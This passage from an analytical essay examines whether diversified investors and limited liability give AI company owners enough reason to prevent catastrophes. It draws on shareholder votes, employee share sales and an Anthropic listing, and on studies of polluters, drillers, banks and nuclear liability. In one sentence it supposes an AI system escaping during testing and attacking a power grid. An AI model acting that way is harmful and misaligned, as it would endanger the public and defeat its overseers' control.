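Universal owners also need enough votes to outvote insiders. Tallarita examined 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies and found that those in which an insider owned more than 20 percent of the shares made up 61 percent of the group's market value. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, the figure was 94 percent. Large technology companies can be just as hard to influence, because special classes of shares let founders keep control without owning most of the company.

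### One manager, many funds

The three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each run many funds with different holdings. American law requires a manager to act for the investors in each fund separately, so it can't sacrifice one fund to help the others.

Tallarita tested how serious this conflict could be. He imagined an emissions cut that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and benefit all other companies by $1.2 trillion. He then estimated its effect on the twenty index funds run by these managers that owned the most Exxon stock. A State Street fund that tracked the S&P 500 index of large American companies would have gained $2.6 billion. State Street's energy fund, about a sixteenth of the size, would have lost $4.2 billion. Overall, State Street's funds in the sample would have lost money, even though the market would have gained.

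For AI, the conflict would arise in technology funds, which would receive a large share of the gains from faster deployment but own few of the hotels, factories and hospitals that an accident might damage. A manager who asked AI companies to slow down would be acting against the interests of those funds' investors.

Condon thinks the conflict is manageable. Managers usually vote the same way for all their funds, and regulators are unlikely to punish them if they can give a plausible business reason. Most pension funds avoid the conflict because they pay all their members from a single pool. Tallarita replies that if a manager openly reduced the value of energy companies, investors would leave its energy funds and might sue.

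Directors owe their duties to their own company, and the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock have argued that this prevents them from harming that company to benefit shareholders who own other companies. Gordon (2023) answers that courts already let directors favour one group of shareholders. In a well-known case, a court let the oil company Sinclair make a subsidiary it controlled pay out cash that the subsidiary could have spent on exploration. Gordon asks why directors who can accommodate a controlling owner in this way can't also accommodate diversified owners.

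Even if the law allowed it, the investors might not gain. Gosling, in *Universal owners and climate change*, doubts that limiting warming to 1.5°C would maximise the value of a diversified portfolio, and thinks investors could do little to achieve it. Preventing an AI catastrophe might be more likely to maximise portfolio value, because the damage could come sooner and cost more, but it is much less clear that investors could do much to prevent one.

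### How investors have voted on AI

Shareholders of listed American companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. The votes are usually not binding, but they show what large investors will support in public. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported on 15 AI-related resolutions, apparently voted on in 2024, most of them at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. BlackRock supported one, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. On average, European asset managers backed the resolutions 75 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for American managers. Large managers on both continents hold diversified portfolios, so clients, politics and law probably affect their votes at least as much as the universal owner's incentive does.

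Average shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. These averages do not show how each asset manager voted. But they would probably have been higher if BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had all regularly voted in favour, because the three together are the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies, by a count that Tallarita cites.

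Founders control 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, which accounts for part of the low support. In 2026, a proposal to assess the risks of using outside data to train AI received 12.3 percent of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2 percent at Meta. If the founders voted against it and all other shareholders voted, about 26 percent of the non-founder votes at each company were in favour. Under the same assumptions, support for a proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI oversight rises from 3.7 percent to only about 8 percent.

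The votes are an imperfect test of the universal-owner argument, because the proposals Glass Lewis describes concerned matters such as data centre emissions, deepfakes and discrimination, and none was a request to delay a dangerous system. Investors may also have thought a problem was serious but disliked the proposed solution. Glass Lewis suggests this about the audit committee proposal, since many audit committees are already overworked.

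In 2026, the US securities regulator largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals, whose subjects included AI (Grogan-Fenn, *Resolution Rejections*, 2026), and none went to a vote. Across all US companies, investors submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026).

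Large investors can also press companies in private, so votes may understate their influence. But Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview* (2026) says these conversations have become more guarded since the regulator tightened its guidance on how hard big shareholders can press companies before they must disclose more.

Some diversified investors do ask AI companies about harm to outsiders. In June 2026, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a demand that Alphabet explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Other investors are more concerned about whether AI will be profitable. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page notes that even the leading AI developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society", but the group has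 filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking for reports on the return on their AI spending.

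## Can investors take their gains before the harm arrives?

The owners in the earlier examples keep their shares until the accident happens or doesn't. Real investors can sell years earlier, because a share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. Someone who backed an AI company in 2023 may be able to sell at a large profit in 2026, even if nobody learns until 2035 whether its technology was safe.

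### Ways to cash out

A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the company sometimes organises a tender offer, in which employees or early investors sell shares to new investors at a set price. Founders also sell privately. Jin's *Startup Founders Use Record-High Valuations to Cash Out Earlier* describes a founder of the software company Pipe who sold some of his shares two years after starting it. Investors used to avoid buying from founders so early because they feared sudden wealth would weaken the founders' motivation.

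A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets anyone buy a company's shares. The company usually sells new shares and keeps the money, and existing holders may sell some of their own. A lock-up then stops most insiders from selling, typically for 90 or 180 days according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*.

Owners can also sell the whole company. The buyer takes on its liabilities and often holds back part of the price for a year or two in case problems emerge. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its founders and best staff. The start-up passes much of the fee to its investors, continues as a smaller company and remains responsible for any harm it has already done. Finally, a company can pay its owners through dividends or by buying back their shares.

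| Route | Who pays the departing owners | What victims could later claim from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offer to new investors | New investors | Unchanged |
| Existing shares sold in a listing | New investors | Unchanged |
| New shares sold in a listing | Nobody, because the company keeps the money | More, until the company spends it |
| Sale of the whole company | The acquirer | Usually unchanged |
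| Licence-and-hire deal | The start-up, out of the fee | Usually less |
| Dividend or buyback | The company | Less |

### A ten-year fund and a slow harm

A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years, with a possible extension of a year or two, and must sell its stakes before it closes. Some harms take much longer to appear. Asbestos diseases commonly develop 20 to 50 years after exposure. Purdue Pharma introduced the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A fund that backed such a product at the start would normally have closed and paid out its profits long before the claims overwhelmed the company.

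Suppose a product has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. An investor who sells after two years faces a 2 percent chance of losing everything, compared with 18 percent for someone who holds the shares for 20 years.

Selling early helps investors less when the harm comes quickly. An AI system that escaped during testing and attacked a power grid could ruin its developer before investors had sold any shares.

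### Does the seller pay through a lower price?

Selling early doesn't by itself let an owner avoid the loss. The successful company in the earlier example is worth $300 billion but has a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of harm. Buyers who know this and care only about their average return will pay $270 billion. The sellers give up $30 billion, the same amount they could have expected to lose by keeping their shares.

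But the expected harm is $500 billion, so the price reflects only 6 percent of it. Buyers don't deduct the other $470 billion because limited liability will protect them too. If buyers are well informed, early exit therefore leaves the original problem unchanged.

If buyers underestimate the danger, the sellers avoid part of their loss. Buyers who believe the chance of an accident is 2 percent will pay $294 billion, which is $24 billion too much. The effect on safety may matter more than the overpayment. The owners of this company were willing to spend $3 billion to halve the risk, because that cut their expected loss by $15 billion. If buyers can't tell whether the company has taken the precaution, it adds nothing to the price, so owners who plan to sell everything won't pay for it. Owners who bear the whole cost before selling will still pay if they plan to keep more than a fifth of the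 company.

Suspicious buyers don't restore the incentive to be careful. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that people who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price for either. Similarly, investors who suspect hidden dangers may pay less for every AI company. Sellers as a group then gain nothing from hiding the dangers, but a careful company gets no better price than a careless one. Securities law helps a little, because sellers who hide a known danger risk a fraud suit, but it can't make them disclose a danger that nobody has measured.

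Optimistic buyers can also lead investors to fund ventures they would otherwise refuse. Suppose the original $10 billion venture had a 3 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent. It would be worth only $8.1 billion on average to investors who kept their shares, so they wouldn't fund it. But if they expect to sell early to people who think the chance is 6 percent, they can hope for $16.2 billion. The later buyers overpay, and outsiders face an accident risk they would otherwise have avoided. This is more likely with private companies, because pessimists have no easy way to bet against them. Once a company is listed, pessimists can borrow its shares and sell them, which tends to push an inflated price down.

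Owners can protect their gains by taking money out of the company, even when everybody understands the danger. If the $300 billion company pays $100 billion in dividends before an accident, the owners normally keep that money and victims can claim only the remaining $200 billion. The precaution is then worth $10 billion to the owners instead of $15 billion.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

Top executives at the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers came out ahead overall, even though both banks collapsed in 2008 and shareholders who held on lost nearly everything. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann added up the cash these executives had received from bonuses and share sales since 2000. It came to about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, both well above the value of the shares the executives had owned at the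 start of the period. Many commentators had concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking because they wrongly assumed that the executives had lost their fortunes too.

Most of the cash came from selling shares over several years. An executive who sells steadily while the price is high will have taken out a lot of money by the time it falls, even without foreseeing the disaster.

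Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann claimed only that pay could not be ruled out as a cause of the risk-taking. The executives also lost a great deal. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns, sold his stake for about $61 million, when it had been worth around $1 billion a year earlier. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied a larger group of bank chief executives and found that they had not reduced their shareholdings ahead of the crisis. This is evidence against the idea that executives deliberately sold their shares to escape the losses, but years of earlier sales may still have made them less careful.

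### The Sacklers and Purdue Pharma

The Sackler family owned Purdue privately, so they could take money straight from the company. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading people about OxyContin's risk of addiction. Over the next decade the family withdrew about $11 billion, roughly three-quarters of the company's assets, according to the US Supreme Court. Nearly half of this went to taxes. When Purdue filed for bankruptcy, the states alone claimed losses of more than $2 trillion, although no court tested that figure.

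Creditors can sometimes recover such payments under fraudulent transfer law. They have to show that the company meant to put the money out of their reach, or that it received too little in return when it was insolvent or close to it. Time limits also restrict which payments they can recover. The limit is two years under federal bankruptcy law and about four under most state laws, though some courts allow up to ten when the federal tax authority is among the creditors. A four-year limit would have excluded everything the Sacklers withdrew before September 2015.

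The money came through a settlement, without a final judgment on these claims or on the victims' own suits against the family. The family first offered more than $4 billion, and later up to $6 billion, in return for protection from all further opioid lawsuits. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court could not impose that protection on people who had not agreed to it. Under a new plan, approved by a judge in November 2025, the family will pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue will pay about $900 million. Creditors who don't consent keep their right to sue the family.

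The family will therefore return up to 59 percent of what it withdrew, much of it decades later. That is more than the time limits alone would suggest, but the recovery depended on the owners being few, identifiable and still rich. Victims have much less legal recourse against an investor who sold shares to somebody else, because the company paid that investor nothing, so there is no transfer to reverse.

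### Cashing out of AI companies

Employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have sold shares several times before the company has listed on a stock exchange. In late 2024 they sold about $1.5 billion of shares to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to a group of investors at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had reportedly allowed sales of more than $10 billion, so some employees evidently preferred to wait. The company now plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

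Its rival Anthropic held a similar sale in 2025, buying the shares with its own money. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The buyback totalled several hundred million dollars. Those who sold missed a large later gain on those shares, since the listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all employee options and similar rights.

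Investors have also put very high values on AI companies that had no product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion that July, three months before it released its first product. This money went to the companies, not to their shareholders. But at such valuations, an early shareholder who finds a willing buyer could make a fortune before the company has deployed anything.

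The licence-and-hire deal between Google and the chatbot company Character.AI comes closest to a case of investors leaving before a claim. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion for a licence and hired the founders, and the start-up's investors were paid at about two and a half times its last valuation. That October, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots sued the company, its founders and Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Nothing public suggests that the investors saw the suit coming. The case shows that investors can leave before a claim, but it offers little evidence about catastrophes because Google could easily pay for a harm of this size.

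### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and existing shareholders received less than 2 percent of the money raised from the public offering and a private sale of new shares. When the offering closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) had sold 1,103,351,354 new shares at $83 each, and existing shareholders had sold 23,648,646. The company received $91.6 billion of the offering's $93.5 billion total, before fees. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of new shares privately. These figures do not fit well with the analyst Trevor Noren's argument, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, that listings increasingly serve to return value to private investors instead of creating it for public ones.

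Many news reports give a lower total. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, put it at $81.3 billion, which leaves out 147 million extra new shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Three days before the closing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a sale of 825 million shares. The offer then grew by 302 million shares, all of them new, so the number coming from existing holders did not change.

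The existing holders who sold were the seven co-founders, who each received about $280 million at the final price. Each planned to keep shares worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so each sold roughly 1.4 percent of their holdings. Even this was unusual, because no existing holders sold in the year's other big technology listings, SpaceX and Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

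The first day's trading did not suggest that the founders had sold at an inflated price. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, and the founders would have received 17 percent more by selling at the closing price. One day's trading can't show whether either price was right. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20 percent of the offer was set aside for small investors, who are likely to know less about AI risk than the company's staff. The prospectus gave them some warning by mentioning existential risks to humanity.

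The offer figures understate how much insiders could cash out, because they leave out what employees sell on the exchange afterwards. On the first day of trading, directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares. At $83 those were worth $26 billion, 13 times what the founders sold in the offer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* took the full schedule from the preliminary prospectus:

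| When holders may sell | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 316 million |
| 27th to 76th day, in four stages | 1.3 billion |
| After the 2026 annual results, in six stages | 4.1 billion |
| After first-quarter 2027 results or on the 180th day, then in four more stages | 4.8 billion |
| After second-quarter 2027 results, in six stages | 3.1 billion |
| After third-quarter 2027 results or on the 365th day | 1.9 billion |

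International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* estimated that employees' combined stake was worth $232 billion at the offer price. Employees could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell up to another 35 percent after the annual results, though many holders will probably keep their shares. After that, most must arrange their sales in advance under a written plan, and many must wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who discovers a serious danger can't rush to sell before the public hears about it. But the plans don't prevent the kind of steady selling that protected the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman.

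The founders and some of the largest shareholders have to wait longest. They can sell up to 29 percent of their shares after the first-quarter results or on the 180th day, whichever comes first, and the rest after the third-quarter results or on the 365th day. Until then they will keep far more than the one-fifth stake that was enough to justify the $3 billion precaution in the earlier example, so their financial reason to protect the company has hardly changed.

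Anthropic is also not paying its owners out of company funds. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the company said in its filing that it expects to pay no dividend "in the foreseeable future". The money from the listing is therefore available to meet claims for now, but probably not for long. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed about $895 billion to buying and leasing equipment and services, nearly all of it for computing.

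Lock-ups are meant to stop a rush of insider sales from driving down the share price, so their length isn't based on how long a danger takes to appear. If Anthropic's models cause a catastrophe in early 2027, the founders will still own almost all the shares they own now. But they and all the other early shareholders will have had years to sell if the harm emerges in the 2030s.

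## Do firms take more risk when their owners have less to lose?

If the argument so far is right, owners who stand to lose less from an accident will spend less to prevent it. Economists have tested this with natural experiments, in which a court ruling or a new law changes how much some owners can lose but doesn't affect similar owners. If the affected owners then become less careful than the others, the change in liability is a likely reason. Most of these experiments involve polluting industries or American banks before the Second World War.

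### Toxic waste after a Supreme Court ruling

Since 1980, a US federal law known as Superfund has made companies pay to clean up land they have contaminated. Cleaning up one of the most dangerous sites costs $43 million on average, and the subsidiary that caused the damage may be unable to afford it. Until 1998, courts in different regions disagreed about when the parent company had to pay the rest. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while others required grounds to "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the legal separation between the two companies. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so a parent now pays only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting site.

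Suppose a subsidiary worth $20 million will cause pollution with an average clean-up cost unless it buys a $30 million filtering system. Under the broader tests, the parent would lose $43 million without the system, so it would have good reason to buy it. After the ruling, the parent would lose only the $20 million subsidiary, so letting the pollution happen would cost it less than buying the system.

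Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling reduced parents' liability with plants in regions where courts had already used the narrow test. Their data covered the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground waste at the affected plants rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. At plants with a listed parent, it rose by about 17 percent. Many comparisons were between plants with the same parent, so a change in a company's general attitude to pollution can't explain the result.

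Plants without a parent company, for which the ruling changed nothing, did not pollute more. Emissions into air and water, which Superfund clean-ups seldom deal with, showed no clear change either. The affected plants made at least 15 percent fewer improvements to their production processes, such as installing conveyors that don't spill toxic material, while their output and employment hardly changed. The extra waste therefore seems to have come from taking less care, as Shavell's model predicts, rather than from making more goods.

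The increase came mostly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. It was also about three times as large when a listed parent was relatively close to financial distress, which fits the earlier argument about gambling near failure. Executives' pay seems to have mattered too, since the increase was concentrated in companies whose executives gained most from larger swings in the share price. But Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons, because within these smaller groups the affected plants already differed from the others in several ways before the ruling.

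The main weakness is how Akey and Appel measured the waste. Nearly 85 percent of the reports, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, list no ground waste. They therefore used a logarithmic scale that can include zeros. The 5 to 9 percent increase is a percentage of the average on that scale, so it doesn't mean that pounds of waste rose by 5 to 9 percent. The zeros don't seem to produce the result, though, because the increase was 7.5 to 9.6 percent on the same scale among plants that had reported ground waste before the ruling. Companies also report their own emissions, although they can be fined for false reports.

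A separate federal law regulated waste at working plants throughout this period. The study therefore measures the effect of liability where regulation already exists. The effect could be larger for a new technology that nobody regulates yet.

### Who does the dangerous work?

Liability can also change which companies do dangerous work. An oil driller that goes bankrupt may leave behind wells that the state has to plug. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, as the American Economic Association explains. Insurers charged each driller according to its finances and safety record. Small companies that had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage now had to pay for the risk in advance, while large companies that already expected to pay for their own damage had little reason to change.

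Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

The comparison between small and large drillers has a weakness, because a fall in oil prices or a shortage of credit could also hurt small companies more than large ones. Some small drillers may have cut back because they couldn't afford the premium, not because they were dangerous.

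The law did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. In a single year around the start of the pandemic, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas and left many more wells behind, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. The state requires companies to provide bonds, a form of financial guarantee, before they start to operate, but the size of a bond depends on how many wells the company has. A campaigner quoted in the article expected taxpayers to pay for much of the plugging.

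Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, attribute the growth in small hazardous firms between 1967 and 1980, which Hansmann and Kraakman cited, to changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s. Large companies faced larger claims, but could avoid paying them by letting small, separate firms do the work that might make people ill. They had the strongest reason to do this when diseases appeared decades after exposure, because a small firm might have closed by then. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern for hazardous materials. Companies that faced legal claims were less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves, and small firms' production in those industries increased.

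The number of small firms can also grow when nobody is trying to avoid a claim. Hamilton (2000) showed in a theoretical model that greater product liability can attract small, high-cost firms to a market with weak competition, if the average damage rises with the industry's output. Researchers therefore can't tell which explanation is right just by counting new firms.

Stricter rules reduced small firms' production in Texas, whereas in the earlier evidence they came before an increase in the number of small firms. These findings are consistent because the rules differed. Larger damages claims can push dangerous work towards firms that can't pay them, while a rule that makes every firm arrange payment in advance removes those firms' advantage.

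### Banks whose shareholders could pay twice

American banks provide a longer series of tests. From the nineteenth century until the 1930s, most of them operated under double liability. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value, or face value, of their shares, which at these banks was the amount originally paid in. Someone with shares of $1,000 par value could lose them and owe another $1,000. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system, said the rule would keep owners and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations".

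By 1930, the federal government and 34 states required double liability, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. Ten states had ordinary limited liability for the banks they chartered, Colorado had triple liability and California had unlimited liability. Owners of similar banks on either side of a state border could therefore have very different amounts to lose.

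Owners could not easily avoid the charge by selling their shares. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) explains that shareholders who sold after a bank got into trouble remained liable. In some states, sellers remained liable for up to a year if the buyer couldn't pay, even if the bank was still open when they sold.

Double liability is a useful test because shareholders paid only after the bank had failed, so the rule gave the bank no extra money to help it survive. If banks with double liability failed less often, it was probably because their owners, managers or depositors behaved differently.

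Esty's *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (1998) covers 84 listed banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks whose shareholders faced stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and their share prices varied less. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when, in theory, owners have most to gain from a gamble. But the sample was small, and the three states differed in more than their liability rules. Calomiris and Wilson later studied about 40 New York City banks from 1929 to 1933 and found the reverse, that asset values varied less at banks with limited liability.

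Many bank shareholders had no part in running the bank. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied the personal liability of the bankers who did. Nineteenth-century New England states passed laws that let a married woman keep her own property, which put it out of reach of her husband's creditors. A banker who married after such a law had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married before it.

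Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after a law reduced their liability borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and younger bankers might have taken more risk anyway. But age doesn't easily explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

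The marriage laws also allow a test of Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that limited liability helps to finance worthwhile but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues found that, among about 1,000 firms in the 1870 census of manufacturers, those in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power, a new technology with high upfront costs. But it made no difference whether the bank presidents had married before or after a law. The extra risks these bankers took don't seem to have helped firms pay for steam power, though it was only one investment among many.

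### Four thousand banks in the Great Depression

Aldunate and colleagues collected records covering 1928 to February 1933 for about 4,200 state-regulated banks. They matched six states with ordinary limited liability to neighbouring states with double liability, and compared banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district. About 29 percent of the banks with double liability got into trouble, compared with 37 percent of those with limited liability. A gap this large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100 if the liability rule had no effect.

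| What happened to the bank | Difference at banks with limited liability, percentage points | Relative to banks with double liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed permanently | +3.1 | 20% more |
| Merged into another bank | +5.9 | 69% more |
| Closed and later reopened | −0.9 | 27% fewer |
| Raised new capital under pressure | +0.7 | 33% more |
| Any of these | +8.4 | 29% more |

Some banks had more than one of these problems, so the separate differences don't add up exactly to the total. Mergers count as trouble because weak banks often survived only by finding a stronger bank to take over their debts.

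In 1928, before the crisis, the banks with limited liability had not borrowed more or held less cash than the others. A Cato Institute research brief on banks in New York and New Jersey also found no significant difference in cash or capital before the Depression. The extra risk therefore probably came from something outsiders couldn't see, such as riskier loans before 1929 or bigger gambles after the first losses. Borrowers' failure to repay on time was the most important reason for the extra permanent closures, and runs by depositors contributed only about 30 percent as much.

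The study covers thousands of banks but only twelve states, so other differences between the states could account for part of the gap. Aldunate and colleagues compared the states' other banking rules and the quality of their supervisors, and found no consistent pattern. When they adjusted for all these differences together, the gap fell from 8.4 to 6.3 percentage points. They also used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to adjust for local economic conditions. The gap then grew to about 10 points but was less certain, since one that large could appear by chance about 1 time in 10.

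### Failures that double liability did not prevent

Grossman (2001) concluded in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee that banks would survive a general crisis. His state-level data for 1892 to 1930 show fewer bank failures under double liability in normal times but more during banking crises, especially in 1930.

Grossman's crisis result conflicts with that of Aldunate and colleagues, whose method deals better with one likely cause of the difference. Banking panics were often regional, and small rural banks failed far more often than large ones. Statewide totals can mix these effects with the effect of the liability rule, while comparing similar banks in neighbouring states mostly avoids this. The question still isn't settled, because Mitchener's county-level study of 1929 to 1933, which Aldunate and colleagues cite, found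 no significant relationship between shareholder liability and bank closures.

Even in the study most favourable to double liability, almost three in ten banks that had it got into trouble. Owners who fear having to pay again if their bank fails can refuse a reckless loan, but they can't prevent a collapse in farm prices or a regional panic.

Depositors may also have weakened the rule's effect. If a bank's shareholders owe another payment when it fails, depositors can expect to recover more of their money, so they have less reason to watch the bank closely. Anderson, Barth and Choi found that banks with less shareholder liability lost more deposits during the Depression, and argued that their depositors had been watching more carefully. Aldunate and colleagues think the depositors left because those banks were in worse condition. If careful depositors did restrain the banks with limited liability,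 these comparisons understate how much the owners' incentives matter. People living near a dangerous plant can't restrain its owners by withdrawing money, as depositors can with a bank.

Bank failures during the crisis left many shareholders, including people who had taken no part in managing the bank, with large bills when they were already short of money. Their anger helped to end double liability after 1933, and the government relied on deposit insurance and closer supervision instead.

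### California's share prices

If limited liability is worth a lot to shareholders, share prices should rise when they receive it. Researchers have had few chances to test this, because limited liability was already normal by the time large corporations became common, as *Don't Leave Home Without It*, a study of American Express, points out. But until 1929, a shareholder who owned 1 percent of a California company could owe 1 percent of any debt it failed to pay. The state replaced this rule with limited liability between 1929 and 1931.

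In *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, Weinstein (2003) found no evidence that share prices changed when the state adopted limited liability. This result counts against the idea that most shareholders receive a large subsidy from it. In *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers*, Weinstein (2005) concluded that lawyers had wanted the new rule.

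The California evidence is much weaker for dangerous companies. Lenders can charge more interest when they lose their claim on shareholders, so shareholders can make a lasting gain only at the expense of accident victims and others who can't change their terms. At most California companies, accident claims beyond what the company could pay were probably too small to affect the share price. The change also took about two years and coincided with the stock market crash, which would have made a small effect hard to detect.

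Share prices do suggest a gain from the *Bestfoods* case, which concerned only clean-up costs. Akey and Appel found that shares in parent companies with many affected plants gained roughly 1 percent relative to others in the one to two weeks after the Supreme Court heard arguments. But they found no clear gain in the first day or two, when it would have been easiest to attribute to the case, or when the court announced its decision. Investors may already have guessed the outcome, or something other than the case may have raised the prices.

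### From landfills to catastrophes

Together, these studies make it likely that owners and managers take less care when they have less to lose. None of them covers a harm larger than the wealth of a very large company. The largest clean-up claim Akey and Appel mention was $4.8 billion, against Lyondell Chemical. That is about a thousandth of the $5 trillion accident in the earlier example.

The firms that reacted most were small, in debt or close to failure. The state banks in the Depression study, for example, owed depositors and other creditors an average of 82 percent of the value of their assets. Large drillers and financially healthy polluters changed less, the polluters because they could pay for an ordinary clean-up. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars resembles these firms, but it might cause harm it could not pay for. In Shavell's model, the risk a company takes depends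 on how much it has compared with the harm it might do. A $300 billion company that could do $5 trillion of harm could pay for about 6 percent of it, the same share as a subsidiary with $2.6 million that could cause a $43 million clean-up.

The bank results are also hard to apply to a company worth far more than its investors paid in, because the extra amount shareholders could lose under double liability depended on their original payment. At the state banks in the Depression study, the paid-in amount was about half of the owners' total stake, so double liability increased what they could lose by about half. In the earlier example, investors put in $10 billion and the successful company was worth $300 billion, so the same rule would increase what they could lose by only about 3 percent.

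Most of these studies also measured how carefully existing businesses behaved. The question about AI is partly whether investors would have funded the companies at all. The Texas study comes closest to addressing that, because some production stopped when small drillers had to insure. But those drillers used familiar technology, and insurers could judge the danger from their past record.

Polluters and bankers also had experience of the kinds of losses they risked. In 1997, the year before the *Bestfoods* ruling, 48 percent of the listed parent companies that Akey and Appel examined reported an ongoing clean-up. A finance director could estimate the cost of the next one and see how the ruling changed it. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe. Investors who estimate the risk may respond to the cap on their losses much as the polluters did, but investors who never consider the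 risk would fund the company with or without limited liability.

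## What happened when governments limited the losses of nuclear power companies?

In 1954 Congress allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors. The companies had very little experience of accidents, and they asked for a limit on their losses before they would go ahead. Congress gave them one in 1957. Japan, by contrast, decided in 1961 not to limit what a nuclear operator could owe.

### Why limited liability was not enough

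By 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had approved the construction of several large private reactors. But manufacturers and utilities told Congress they would withdraw unless it limited their liability. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse testified in 1956 that his company could not risk its financial stability for a relatively small project. Francis McCune of General Electric made a similar argument the next year.

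Insurers could cover only a small part of the risk. They formed a pool, in which each company took a fraction of every policy, and offered up to $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a draft report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the nuclear regulator.

In March 1957 the Commission published WASH-740, a study of what a major accident might do. In its worst case, a large reactor about 30 miles from a city released half of its radioactive material in bad weather. WASH-740 estimated that this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The insurers' $60 million would have covered less than 1 percent of that damage. Experts consulted for the study estimated the odds of a major release at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per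 year.

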